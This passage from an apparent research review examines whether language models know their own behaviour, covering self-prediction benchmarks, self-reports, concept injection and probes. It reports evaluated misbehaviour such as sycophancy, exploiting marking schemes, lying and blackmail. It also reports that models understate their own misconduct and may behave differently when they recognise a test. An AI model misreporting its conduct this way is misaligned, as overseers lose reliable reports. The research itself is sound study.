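Another way to make prediction harder for a rival is to ask only about arbitrary choices. *Me, Myself, and π* does this with a benchmark meant to isolate a model's access to "its own arbitrary preferences". None of the models was trained for the task.

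The benchmark has four parts. In the first, the model predicts a particular word of the reply it would give to an open-ended request. In the second, it reads a text it wrote earlier and identifies which of several paraphrased prompts produced it. In the third, it writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word. The fourth uses 196 ethical dilemmas with two options each, which the researchers selected from 750 because three other models disagreed about them.

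On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021), but the advantage seems small. In the paper's table of average scores, self-prediction scored 64.2 per cent, lower than five of the ten individual models listed. Nearly every model scored above 90 per cent in the guessing game, so its results hardly distinguish them.

The most interesting result comes from the dilemmas. The researchers compared three sets of probabilities for the two options: p, the model's choice after step-by-step reasoning; p*, its immediate choice without reasoning; and p′, its prediction, also without reasoning, of what it would choose after reasoning. They measured how far apart these were with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

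KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)),

which is 0 when p and q are identical and grows as they diverge. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a model chooses option A 80 per cent of the time after reasoning and 30 per cent of the time on impulse, and that it predicts 70 per cent. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.53 for the impulse and 0.03 for the prediction. GPT-5.2 showed this pattern, and its predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were.

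The paper takes this as proof that models have latent access to their own long-term behaviour. But asking a model to predict its considered judgement may instead make it answer the dilemma more carefully. The paper's analysis of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, gives some support to this explanation. When the model predicted its reasoned choice, its attention in one layer was spread more widely over the prompt, and copying that attention pattern into the immediate response reproduced 23.9 per cent of the change in its preference. The researchers conjecture that the wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model's prediction may reflect a better understanding of the dilemma rather than any knowledge of itself.

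The comparisons between models are also more open to the similarity objection than Binder and colleagues' were, because the rivals were never shown the target's behaviour and had little to go on except their own inclinations. The researchers checked that the models' answers varied by comparing numerical summaries of their meaning, but for the ethical dilemmas the two closest answers had an average similarity of 0.94 out of 1, which does not suggest great diversity. Testing arbitrary preferences does not remove the problem, because although unrelated models differ most on these, a sister model may well share them.

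### Separating access from similarity

The missing control is a rival that closely resembles the target and has been trained in the same way to predict it. Binder and colleagues trained their rivals on the target's behaviour but used unrelated models, as did Karvonen, Ong and colleagues. Song, Mahowald and Hu included sister models but did not train them for the prediction task. A better experiment would combine the two designs by fine-tuning every rival on the same record of the target's behaviour. The rivals would range from unrelated models to versions of the target that differ only in their random seed.

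Some invented numbers show what to look for. Suppose that every model, after training, can correctly work out its own answer to 60 per cent of prompts, that it is wrong about the rest, and that it predicts any target by assuming that the target would answer as it does. If a rival agrees with the target on a share s of prompts, whether or not it can work out its own answer to them, its accuracy is

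0.6 × s.

A sister model that agrees with the target on 90 per cent of prompts would predict its output correctly on 54 per cent, and an unrelated model that agrees on half would be right on 30 per cent. The target always agrees with itself, so it would be right on 60 per cent. In all three cases accuracy is 0.6 times the rate of agreement, so similarity accounts for the whole difference. Comparing only the target with the unrelated model would still show an advantage of 30 points, larger than any that Binder and colleagues reported. Privileged access in a stronger sense would put the target's accuracy clearly above 60 per cent, at 70 per cent, say.

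Self-simulation could never produce such a jump. It depends only on the weights and the prompt, so an exact copy of the target given the same prompt would do equally well. Whether self-simulation still counts as privileged access depends on whether a copy is an outsider, and Li's definition raised the same difficulty. To show that a model has access that a copy lacks, researchers would need to ask about a state that exists only in one particular run and that the copy could not reconstruct from the text.

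## Whether a model's description of its own conduct is about that model

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model will probably want to know whether it would give in to a user who is wrong, misuse a tool or lie under pressure. The simplest way to find out would be to ask it. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model's answers to such questions describe that model in particular or would fit any AI assistant equally well.

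### Predicting rates of behaviour

The nine evaluations cover demographic bias, factual accuracy, sycophancy, exploiting a flawed marking scheme, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's booking rules, transferring an airline customer to a human, and extreme scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone, leak documents or let a person die.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the sycophancy test, a condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. A prediction method must give a rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. As an invented example, suppose a model gives way on 10 per cent of law questions, 30 per cent of chemistry questions and 50 per cent of history questions. Predictions of 5, 10 and 15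 per cent would score a perfect 1 because they rise in step with the measured rates, even though they are far too low. A prediction of 0 for every subject would score 0.

The measured rates are uncertain too. The accuracy test used 20 questions per subject, and a model that could answer 70 per cent of all possible questions in a subject will often score 60 or 80 per cent on a sample of that size. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling for each model on each evaluation, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach against such imperfect measurements. They excluded combinations of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71, and those in which the model behaved identically in every condition.

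The study compared fifteen prediction methods on twelve model entries from six labs. Six entries are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. For nearly all the evaluations, the study chose each method's settings on one part of the conditions, recorded thirteen expected outcomes, and then scored the remaining conditions once. Nine of the thirteen expectations were met, and a tenth was partly met.

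On the first part of the data, models' answers seemed to fit their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour on two evaluations, by 0.21 and 0.17. On a held-back test set, those differences were −0.11 and 0.03. Without the test set, the study might have reported two areas of self-knowledge that don't exist.

### The same question about AI agents in general

A model might predict its own behaviour well only because it has learned how AI assistants tend to behave, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers knew what tends to sway people. The study's main control is therefore to ask the model the same question, with the same information, about "capable AI agents in general". If the model has information specific to itself, it should predict its own behaviour more accurately when the question is about itself.

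| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's statement about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's statement about AI agents in general, from a similar description | 0.16 |
| The model's statement about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's statement about AI agents in general, after seeing the items | 0.28 |
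| Other models' statements about themselves, after seeing the items, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

When models were given only a description, what they said about themselves was almost unrelated to what they did. Their answers matched their behavior better when they saw the test items, but the improvement was just as large when the question was about AI agents in general. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error.

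The last two rows make self-report look worse than it is. Averaging many models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors, so 0.35 does not mean that any one of the other models had better information about the target. Calculating the average behaviour of other models also requires measuring them under the same conditions. Blandfort and Pawar use this average to separate shared from individual behaviour, not as a standard that self-report has to meet.

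A fairer comparison is between how well each model's answers fit its own behaviour and how well they fit the behaviour of other models. After seeing the items, models gave answers that correlated 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. The difference of 0.02 is very little support for the claim that the answers are about the model giving them.

The generic question has a weakness as a control, because a model could answer it by working out what it would do itself and assuming that other agents are similar. The data used for choosing settings show some sign of this. When models predicted the accuracy of another, named model, their answers fitted their own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Blandfort and Pawar also rewrote the framing in the third person, so that "you" appeared nowhere before the question, and the two versions still scored 0.37 and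 0.38. But the models still read the test items and may have worked through them, so equal scores on the two questions don't rule out self-simulation. The 0.02 is better evidence against this, because the answers of a model that relied heavily on simulating itself should fit its own behaviour clearly better than any other model's.

Running the target model on substitute scenarios was an unreliable alternative to asking it. Another model wrote new scenarios from each description, and the researchers measured what the target model did in them. The predictions scored only 0.14 on average, but they reached 0.56 on the scenarios involving blackmail, leaks and lethal inaction, where they beat every other method.

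### Where models agree

No model can show self-knowledge on a test where all models behave alike. To estimate how much there was to know, Blandfort and Pawar took the correlation r between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and the noise ceiling c. The share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is then

1 − (r/c)².

If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The share was about 0.04 for factual accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. These are upper limits, since some of what is left over may be impossible for any model to report.

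A failure of self-report therefore means little on the accuracy test. It means more on the test of demographic bias, where the share was 0.76 and the models could see everything that defined each condition. On that test, the question about the model and the question about AI agents in general both scored 0.26. The airline test has even more individual variation, but it is less informative than that suggests because the models saw only the opening of a long interaction and the test set had only seven conditions.

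Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether models that predict a higher rate of misbehaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general do misbehave more than other models, as they should if their answers draw on self-knowledge. Across four versions of the questions, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none was distinguishable from zero. But after Blandfort and Pawar allowed for the average behaviour of other models, the predictions that models made about themselves from the items still correlated 0.12 with what they did. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, but the predictions might also reflect something in the items that matters for assistants generally and that the average of this particular group misses.

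Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, studied the effect of agreement in a simpler setting, using probes instead of self-reports. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict from a model's activations at the end of a question whether it would answer correctly. They then trained other probes to predict the same model's success from a different model's activations on the same question. On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. Only Gemma 2 9B seemed to benefit from using its own activations, which were usually also the best outside predictor of the other models' success.

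However, any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and 75 per cent of the mathematical ones. A probe that perfectly predicted one model's success on the factual questions would therefore be right about another model's success about 80 per cent of the time, without any information about that second model, and wrong on the rest. Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where exactly one of the two models was right. In this test, a model's own activations predicted its success on factual questions better than the other models' activations did, for all three models on all three sets of questions. On mathematics they had no advantage, and on one set of school-level problems the other models' activations mostly did better.

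This makes sense because anyone can see that a mathematical problem is difficult, but not which obscure facts a particular model has retained. The factual advantage appeared only from about layer 10 to 15 onwards, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's attempt to recall the answer.

The advantage is small, though. In a run that added the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap for Gemma on one set of trivia questions was 0.034. The published percentages imply an AUROC of about 0.53 for Gemma's own activations and 0.50 for the best rival's, so even its own activations did little better than guessing on these questions. The choice of questions also inflates the gap, because information in a rival's activations about the rival's own success is misleading on questions where the two models differ. But this can happen only if those activations contain something specific to the rival, so the result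 is still evidence that activations carry model-specific information about success.

This falls short of showing that a model knows whether it will be right, because the information was in the activations, where an operator can read it with the same probe, and the experiment did not test whether the models could put it into words. The experiment does show that a comparison over all questions can miss a real difference between a model and its rivals, so Blandfort and Pawar's separate analysis of individual variation matters more than their headline averages.

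### The flattering shift

Models made more flattering predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misconduct, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average, or 9 points lower after they had seen the items. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory, but models predicted lower rates for themselves on all six misconduct evaluations.

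Bias in their own favour is only one possible reason why models answer differently about themselves. A model asked "Would you do this?" may state a policy, such as "I would not", while a model asked about AI agents in general may estimate how often something happens. With otherwise identical wording, the six smaller models answered exactly zero 72 per cent of the time about themselves and 49 per cent of the time about a typical assistant. On PropensityBench, the test of misusing tools under pressure, these models also predicted zero for every other model the researchers named. They seem reluctant to accuse any identified model, which is hard to explain by self-flattery alone.

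The denials also became stronger when the question made the misconduct more obvious. Given an abstract description, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would exploit the marking scheme 75 per cent of the time. When the prompt explained that this meant choosing a wrong answer for extra points, its prediction fell to zero.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know how often they engage in a behaviour but won't admit it, using a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model reads a list of behaviours and states how many it would engage in, but not which ones. Comparing its totals for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimated rate for that behaviour. On four evaluations, the estimates from the six smaller models had an average correlation of zero with the models' actual behaviour. A few other ways of making admission easier worked for one model each,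 so some withholding does occur. But removing the need to confess did not generally uncover accurate self-knowledge.

When direct measurement is impossible, they recommend asking a model about AI agents in general rather than about itself. This reduces the average understatement. From a description alone, models' predictions were on average 19 points too low for themselves and 7 points too low for AI agents in general. But errors in opposite directions cancel in those averages. Ignoring direction, the typical error was 25 points for the question about the model and 27 for the general one. Switching to the general question therefore gives an operator answers that are less reassuring but no more accurate.

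### Larger models and training on a model's own record

More capable models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, the correlation between self-report and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the three frontier models, with and without reasoning, than for the smaller models. The 95 per cent interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement remains possible. Self-report tended to be better in entries with higher factual accuracy (r = 0.48), but with only twelve entries this could easily be chance.

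Reasoning before answering improved GPT-5.5's predictions about AI agents in general as well as its predictions about itself. The score for its predictions from the items rose from 0.21 to 0.35 when they were about itself, and from 0.18 to 0.46 when they were about AI agents in general. Reasoning seems to have made it better at working out what the items would lead an assistant to do.

Several frontier models never misbehaved on some of the evaluations, which left no variation to predict. If they behaved well because they recognised a test, their denials might be accurate for the test but not for ordinary use. The study does not control for this.

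A developer could instead try to teach a model about itself by fine-tuning it on a record of its own behaviour, but such training also changes the behaviour. Write F(M, r) for the model that results from fine-tuning a model M on a record r, and b for measured behaviour. The developer needs a record that satisfies

b(F(M, r)) = r,

so that the model trained on the record behaves as the record describes. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. One round of training uses the original model's behaviour as r, and nothing guarantees that the equation will then hold.

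They fine-tuned four models to predict how much more readily each endorses a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no", a quirk that varies a lot between models. On 40 kinds of question left out of training, the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's predictions and its own behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93, but the training also shifted the quirk by 0.27 on average. For Gemma 4 31B, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95, and the shift was only 0.05. These figures suggest that the problem was manageable here. The fine-tuned Llama's predictions correlated more closely with its new behaviour than with the old behaviour it had learned from (0.74), so it was not simply repeating a description of its old behaviour.

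The models had more difficulty applying this knowledge to other behaviour. On the test of demographic bias, Gemma's self-reports improved by 0.41 after this training. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12, because the training had made Gemma more typical. The remaining gain of 0.29 may be specific to Gemma. None of the four models improved consistently across the evaluations.

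Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the kind of training Binder and colleagues had used, in which a model learns to predict properties of its next answer. Llama's accuracy at this rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Success at predicting single answers is therefore poor evidence that a model can describe its general conduct. They suggest that a single answer leaves traces in the activations that produce it, so training only has to connect those traces to a report. The rate at which a model behaves a certain way across many situations may not be represented in any single run, even though the weights determine it. A probe trained to predict such rates from the model's activations could test this conjecture.

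### Explanations of particular answers

Users ask a model to explain something it has just done more often than they ask it to predict its behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests these explanations, and its results are more favourable to self-report.

The researchers gave models short descriptions of real cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might leave their job, and asked for a decision and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, received the case and the decision, then predicted what the first model would decide in a similar case, which usually differed in no more than two details. Each predictor did this once without the explanation and once with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same procedure to compare different kinds of explanation.

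If A is the predictors' accuracy with the explanation and B their accuracy without it, the normalized simulatability gain is

(A − B) / (1 − B),

or the fraction of possible improvement that the explanation delivers. For Qwen3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.2 to 81.4 per cent, which is a gain of about 36 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

Some of this benefit came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the decision to change when it stayed the same. The predictor gpt-oss-20b made this mistake in 35 per cent of the cases where the decision had not changed, and explanations cut that to 18 per cent. The two strongest predictors made it less often to begin with, and their overall accuracy rose by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. Almost any sensible explanation might help with this error, so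 the gain alone does not show that a model has special knowledge of itself.

Comparing a model's own explanations with substitutes from other model families tests whether the explanations are about that model. The original explanations did better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain, depending on the family. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the substitutes. Across families, the substitutes gave 88 to 95 per cent of the original gain. A model's own explanation raised the predictors' accuracy by roughly half a point to just over one point more than a substitute did. The difference is statistically significant, but the similarity objection still applies.

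Blandfort and Pawar's results do not contradict this, because they asked for a rate over many situations, before any decision had been made. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* examines explanations of a single decision that the model has just made, which are useful if they identify the details that mattered in that case. A model could identify them by drawing on stored activations or by simulating its answer to a slightly different case, but neither method would reveal how often it gives way to users in general. The two studies roughly agree on what is specific to a model, since both find that other models can supply most of the useful content and that the model's own advantage is small.

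Neither study combined the two methods by asking a model to explain why a typical AI assistant would have made the same decision. If those explanations helped predictors as much as the model's explanations of its own decision, the advantage would come from the model's understanding of the case, not from knowledge of its own reasons.

The results also differ less when the subject is conduct. In most of the cases in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the model predicts something about a person, such as whether they earn more than $50,000. The exception is a set of moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. On these, the average gain was only 6 per cent, against 43 per cent for diagnosing diabetes, and the advantage of a model's own explanation over a substitute fell to 0.9 points. For some models the explanations made predictions worse, with a gain of −30 per cent for Gemma 3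 12B.

For example, GPT-5.2 was given a choice between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it chose to swerve into the men. All five predictors had relied on the explanation and wrongly predicted that it would continue. Explanations misled every predictor in this way in about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

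The case descriptions also make explanation easier than in ordinary use, since they list the features that could have mattered and the model only has to weigh them. In real conversations, Karvonen and colleagues found causes that few people would think to list. One model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When they changed "I'm hooked on" to "I love", the story remained a comedy.

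## Whether a model can report what is in its activations now

Self-simulation cannot explain a correct report about a state that exists in only one run. Researchers can create such a state by concept injection, in which they add a known concept to a model's activations during an unrelated prompt and ask the model whether it notices anything.

### How concept injection works

The researcher first needs a vector for the concept. Lindsey gave Claude models requests such as "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He did the same for many other words and subtracted their average from the activations for bread. This removed what the requests had in common and left a vector v for bread.

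The test itself is a short conversation. The user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half the trials. After the model replies "Ok", the user asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, from the line break before this question to the end of the reply, the program changes the activations h at the chosen layer to

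h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. On control trials it adds nothing.

Trials with and without an injection use identical text, so no one can tell them apart from the prompt alone. If the model reports an injection more often when there was one, the difference must come from the changed activations. The model might still learn of the injection indirectly, because steering it towards bread tends to make it write about bread, and it can read what it has written. In one trial, the model denied having an injected thought, mentioned "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and only then reported that something was odd. Lindsey did not count such replies as successes.

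The injected vector might simply make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, so an internal cause alone does not prove self-monitoring. To test this, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and the rate of "yes" answers did not rise.

### Four experiments on Claude models

In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named about 20 per cent of the injected concepts at the best setting Lindsey found, which was a moderate injection strength at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, still far below 20 per cent.

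The model mostly failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Sometimes it denied an injection while plainly under its influence. With "ocean" injected, it answered that it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." It detected abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" most reliably. It detected random vectors only when they were about four times as strong, and then in 9 of 100 trials.

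The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 replies showed any sign that the model had recognised the concept.

The second experiment tested whether the model can distinguish an injected concept from text it has read. Lindsey showed it a sentence, injected an unrelated word over the sentence's tokens, and asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. At moderate injection strengths Opus 4.1 could often do both, and every model he tested did well above chance. This shows the injection had not overwritten the text. It is weaker evidence of introspection, because a model steered towards "bread" and asked for a word will tend to produce "bread" whether or not it has detected the injection.

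In the third experiment, described earlier, Lindsey forced the model to answer "bread". When an injection beforehand led the model to accept the word as intended, the model often invented a reason why the word had come to mind. The injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the model and had no such effect at the layer that worked best in the first two experiments. Lindsey therefore concludes that the model relies on several separate mechanisms rather than one general ability.

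In the last experiment, Lindsey tested whether models could control their activations. He asked them to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations aligned with the vector for that word. The alignment was stronger when he told the model to think about the word than when he told it not to, but in both cases it was usually higher than for other unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as an instruction. In Opus 4.1, the extra activity faded by the last layer and so hardly affected the output, whereas in the older Claude 3 models it persisted through the last layer. Lindsey acknowledges that these results need not involve introspection, because a model may use the same mechanisms to prepare to write about a topic.

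He says that only the detection and the name of the concept can count as verified. The model may be making it up when it adds that the thought feels "overly intense". Injection is also artificial and never happens to models in training, and he used only a few prompts. He ran the experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

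### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey's main figure combines noticing an injection with naming its content. Lederman and Mahowald separated the two in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and scored only coherent replies.

At the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9 per cent of these replies, but it did not name the right concept more than 13.9 per cent of the time at any layer. For Llama the figures were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

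Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses that named a specific concept, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple". The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. The guesses bore no clear relation to the injected concepts, whereas a model with partial access to the content should produce near misses, such as "toast" for bread.

Correct guesses seem to come from the steering itself. Wrong guesses typically came after about 12 words of the reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words on average for injections at layer 35. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen claimed to detect an injection about as often as before, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is, and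 that continued steering eventually pushes some of the guesses towards the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people invent explanations for a real signal.

If this is right, then in a reply such as "I detect a thought about bread", the words "I detect a thought" may draw on the model's state, while "bread" is just what a steered model tends to write.

Some of the apparent detections are also doubtful, because steering makes the model more willing to accept odd suggestions. Lindsey's control questions were plain, but Lederman and Mahowald also used questions that resembled the injection prompt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at one of the better settings, it answered "yes" 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time when asked whether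 Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The real question still drew more "yes" answers than any of the absurd ones at the better settings, so this willingness explains only part of the apparent detection.

### The circuit behind a detection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), advised by Lindsey, examined the internals of Gemma 3 27B to see how an injection leads the model to answer "yes". They identified two groups of features of the kind that a sparse autoencoder finds.

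"Gate" features push the model towards answering "No" and are most active when there is no injection. "Evidence carrier" features sit in earlier layers, just after the injection, and become more active as it gets stronger. Hundreds of thousands of these features, each sensitive to particular directions, together suppress the gates. This weakens the default "No", so the model can report a detection.

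Interventions support this account. When the researchers returned the top-ranked gates to their normal levels during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' levels from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model claimed to detect an injection up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

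They also tested whether some concept vectors are detected merely because they point in a direction u that favours "yes". If so, for two concepts with vectors A and B, injecting A − B would push the model along u by (A − B)·u, and injecting B − A would push it by the opposite amount, so at most one of the two could cause a detection. But the model detected both injections in 23.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts. A single direction can't explain that, although it may contribute.

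Models seem to learn to tell injections from controls late in training. Gemma's base model, which has only had pre-training, reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. For OLMo 3.1 32B, whose intermediate versions are public, fine-tuning on example dialogues did not help. The false alarms almost disappeared after the next stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. Repeating that stage with the preferences shuffled removed nearly all the benefit. Macar and colleagues did not establish why comparing replies on ordinary subjects has this effect.

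Training can also hide the ability. When the researchers removed the direction that Gemma uses to represent refusals, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, though false alarms also rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. In another test, they trained one extra vector on examples of the task and kept it active. Detection of 100 new concepts rose by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms. The researchers take both results as signs that the model has a capacity ordinary prompts don't bring out. That seems right for the refusal result, which involved no practice on the task, but the gain from the extra vector may owe more to the vector's training.

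### Injections that have already ended

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector still affects the model when it answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector before they asked, and their Qwen model could still detect that it had been there when given an explanatory prompt. They also tested whether the model could pick the concept from a numbered list of nine.

They measured success as mutual information, the amount that the model's choice Y reveals about the injected concept X:

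I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

With nine equally likely concepts, a perfect score is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, and guessing scores 0. The best of 24 prompts gave a score of 1.66 bits. The model's choice, read from a layer near the end, was correct in 99.9 per cent of cases where the concept was "programming" and in none where it was "cats" or "bread".

This may not be evidence against Lederman and Mahowald, because the tasks differ. Picking from a list is easier than naming a concept unaided, and a trace of "death" in the stored keys and values may make the model more likely to answer with the number beside "death" even if it hasn't recognised an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They also found that detection and identification were correlated across prompts in their main model, but the correlation was not significant in either of two larger models.

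Their results depend heavily on the prompt. Accuracy is the average of the correct "yes" and correct "no" rates, so chance is 50 per cent. The model scored 50.1 per cent when the prompt described the injection accurately and gave no background. It scored 68 per cent when asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", and 84 per cent when the prompt also contained meaningless filler text. The document that explained the key-value store helped both Qwen models but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. Injection also changed the main model's answers to questions it found confusing, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with up to 39.1 points on the introspective question.

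### Noise and dropout

One way to avoid arguments about leaking content is to inject a disturbance that doesn't push the model towards any word. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They randomly disturbed the activations of eight open models while the models processed a chosen sentence. Dropout sets each number in a vector to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the average the same. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every number.

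The models read two sentences and had to pick the disturbed one. With a strong enough disturbance, every model was right at least about 80 per cent of the time, and most reached 100 per cent. To check whether the disturbance simply drew the models to that sentence whatever the question, the researchers also asked easy questions, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the correct answer only half the time, yet the models got more than 95 per cent right over a wide range of strengths. For most models, the researchers also ruled out that the model was just picking the sentence that had become less probable.

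Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, could to some extent tell dropout from noise without any examples, and they did better as the disturbance got stronger. Synonyms such as "masking" and "jitter" also worked, but none of 50 unrelated pairs of labels did. Most of the other models did poorly without examples, though they could learn the difference from labelled examples in the prompt. Developers' published descriptions do not indicate that these models were trained with either disturbance, so it is striking that any of them could name it correctly.

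OLMo could already locate a disturbed sentence better than chance after pre-training alone. This does not contradict Macar and colleagues, who asked a yes-or-no question about whether anything had happened. A model only has to compare two sentences to choose between them, but to answer yes or no it also needs a baseline for what is normal and a suitable threshold, which later training may supply.

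### Two conditions for introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh and colleagues argue that results like these do not establish introspection in the strong sense. They set two necessary conditions for it.

Their privileged-access condition requires a report to depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. This is weaker than the cost-based definition discussed earlier, because it does not compare the model with an outsider who reads activations. Their second-order computation condition requires the model to represent something about its own representations. A representation of bread is first-order, while a representation that a thought about bread is present and doesn't belong there would be second-order. Singh and colleagues point out that a model judging the sentiment of a film review also reads its own activations, yet nobody calls that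 introspection.

They apply the first condition to a 2025 experiment based on neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a live score of their own brain activity and learn to change it. Li Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted it to language models. They took sentences about moral and immoral acts, averaged each sentence's activations into one vector a, and computed a score

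s = w·a,

where w is a chosen direction. Sentences with high scores got one label and those with low scores the other. The model saw up to a few hundred labelled sentences in its prompt and had to label a new one.

In some experiments w came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral acts, and in others it was a principal component, one of the directions along which the activations vary most. Llama 3.1 8B improved with more examples and did best with the probe's direction. Among principal components, it did better on those that accounted for more of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their activity.

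They also asked models to write a new sentence that would earn a given label. They measured control as the difference between the average scores for the two labels, divided by the typical spread. The model could shift its score in the requested direction, again most successfully along the probe's direction. But a model that has seen moral sentences with one label and immoral ones with the other can shift its activations simply by writing a moral sentence. Two later studies, *In-Context Neurofeedback* and *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), test control more strictly.

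The labelling task has the same weakness. As described earlier, Singh and colleagues matched the model's results with classifiers that saw only the input. The model then failed on an arbitrary direction, taken from a probe trained on randomly shuffled moral labels. That direction is as much a fact about the activations as any other, but it has no obvious meaning. Ji-An and colleagues could answer that they never claimed models can monitor every direction. Even so, a careful reader of the sentences could have done everything the model did in the labelling task.

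*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) is a harder case because it adds an intervention. It tests whether models can report which of two conflicting beliefs is stronger, such as when a model has learned that Paris is the capital of France but the prompt contains evidence for Rome. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the token vectors for just two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and these again did at least as well as the models. But the original study also injected a state for the false belief while keeping the text fixed, and the models' reports changed to match. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may compute its answer from the names, in which case the injection would disturb that computation without the model consulting its beliefs. This is possible, but they did not test it.

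### Mistaking a suggestion for an injection

Concept injection meets the first condition by design, so Singh and colleagues' objection concerns the second. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. A model that can detect only that its state is unusual will therefore appear to detect that someone altered its activations.

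They separated the two with a third kind of trial, called "gaslight". The researcher leaves the activations alone and puts a suggestion in the prompt, for example by telling the model that it is obsessed with a certain concept and wants to bring everything back to it. The model's state becomes unusual, but only because of what it has read.

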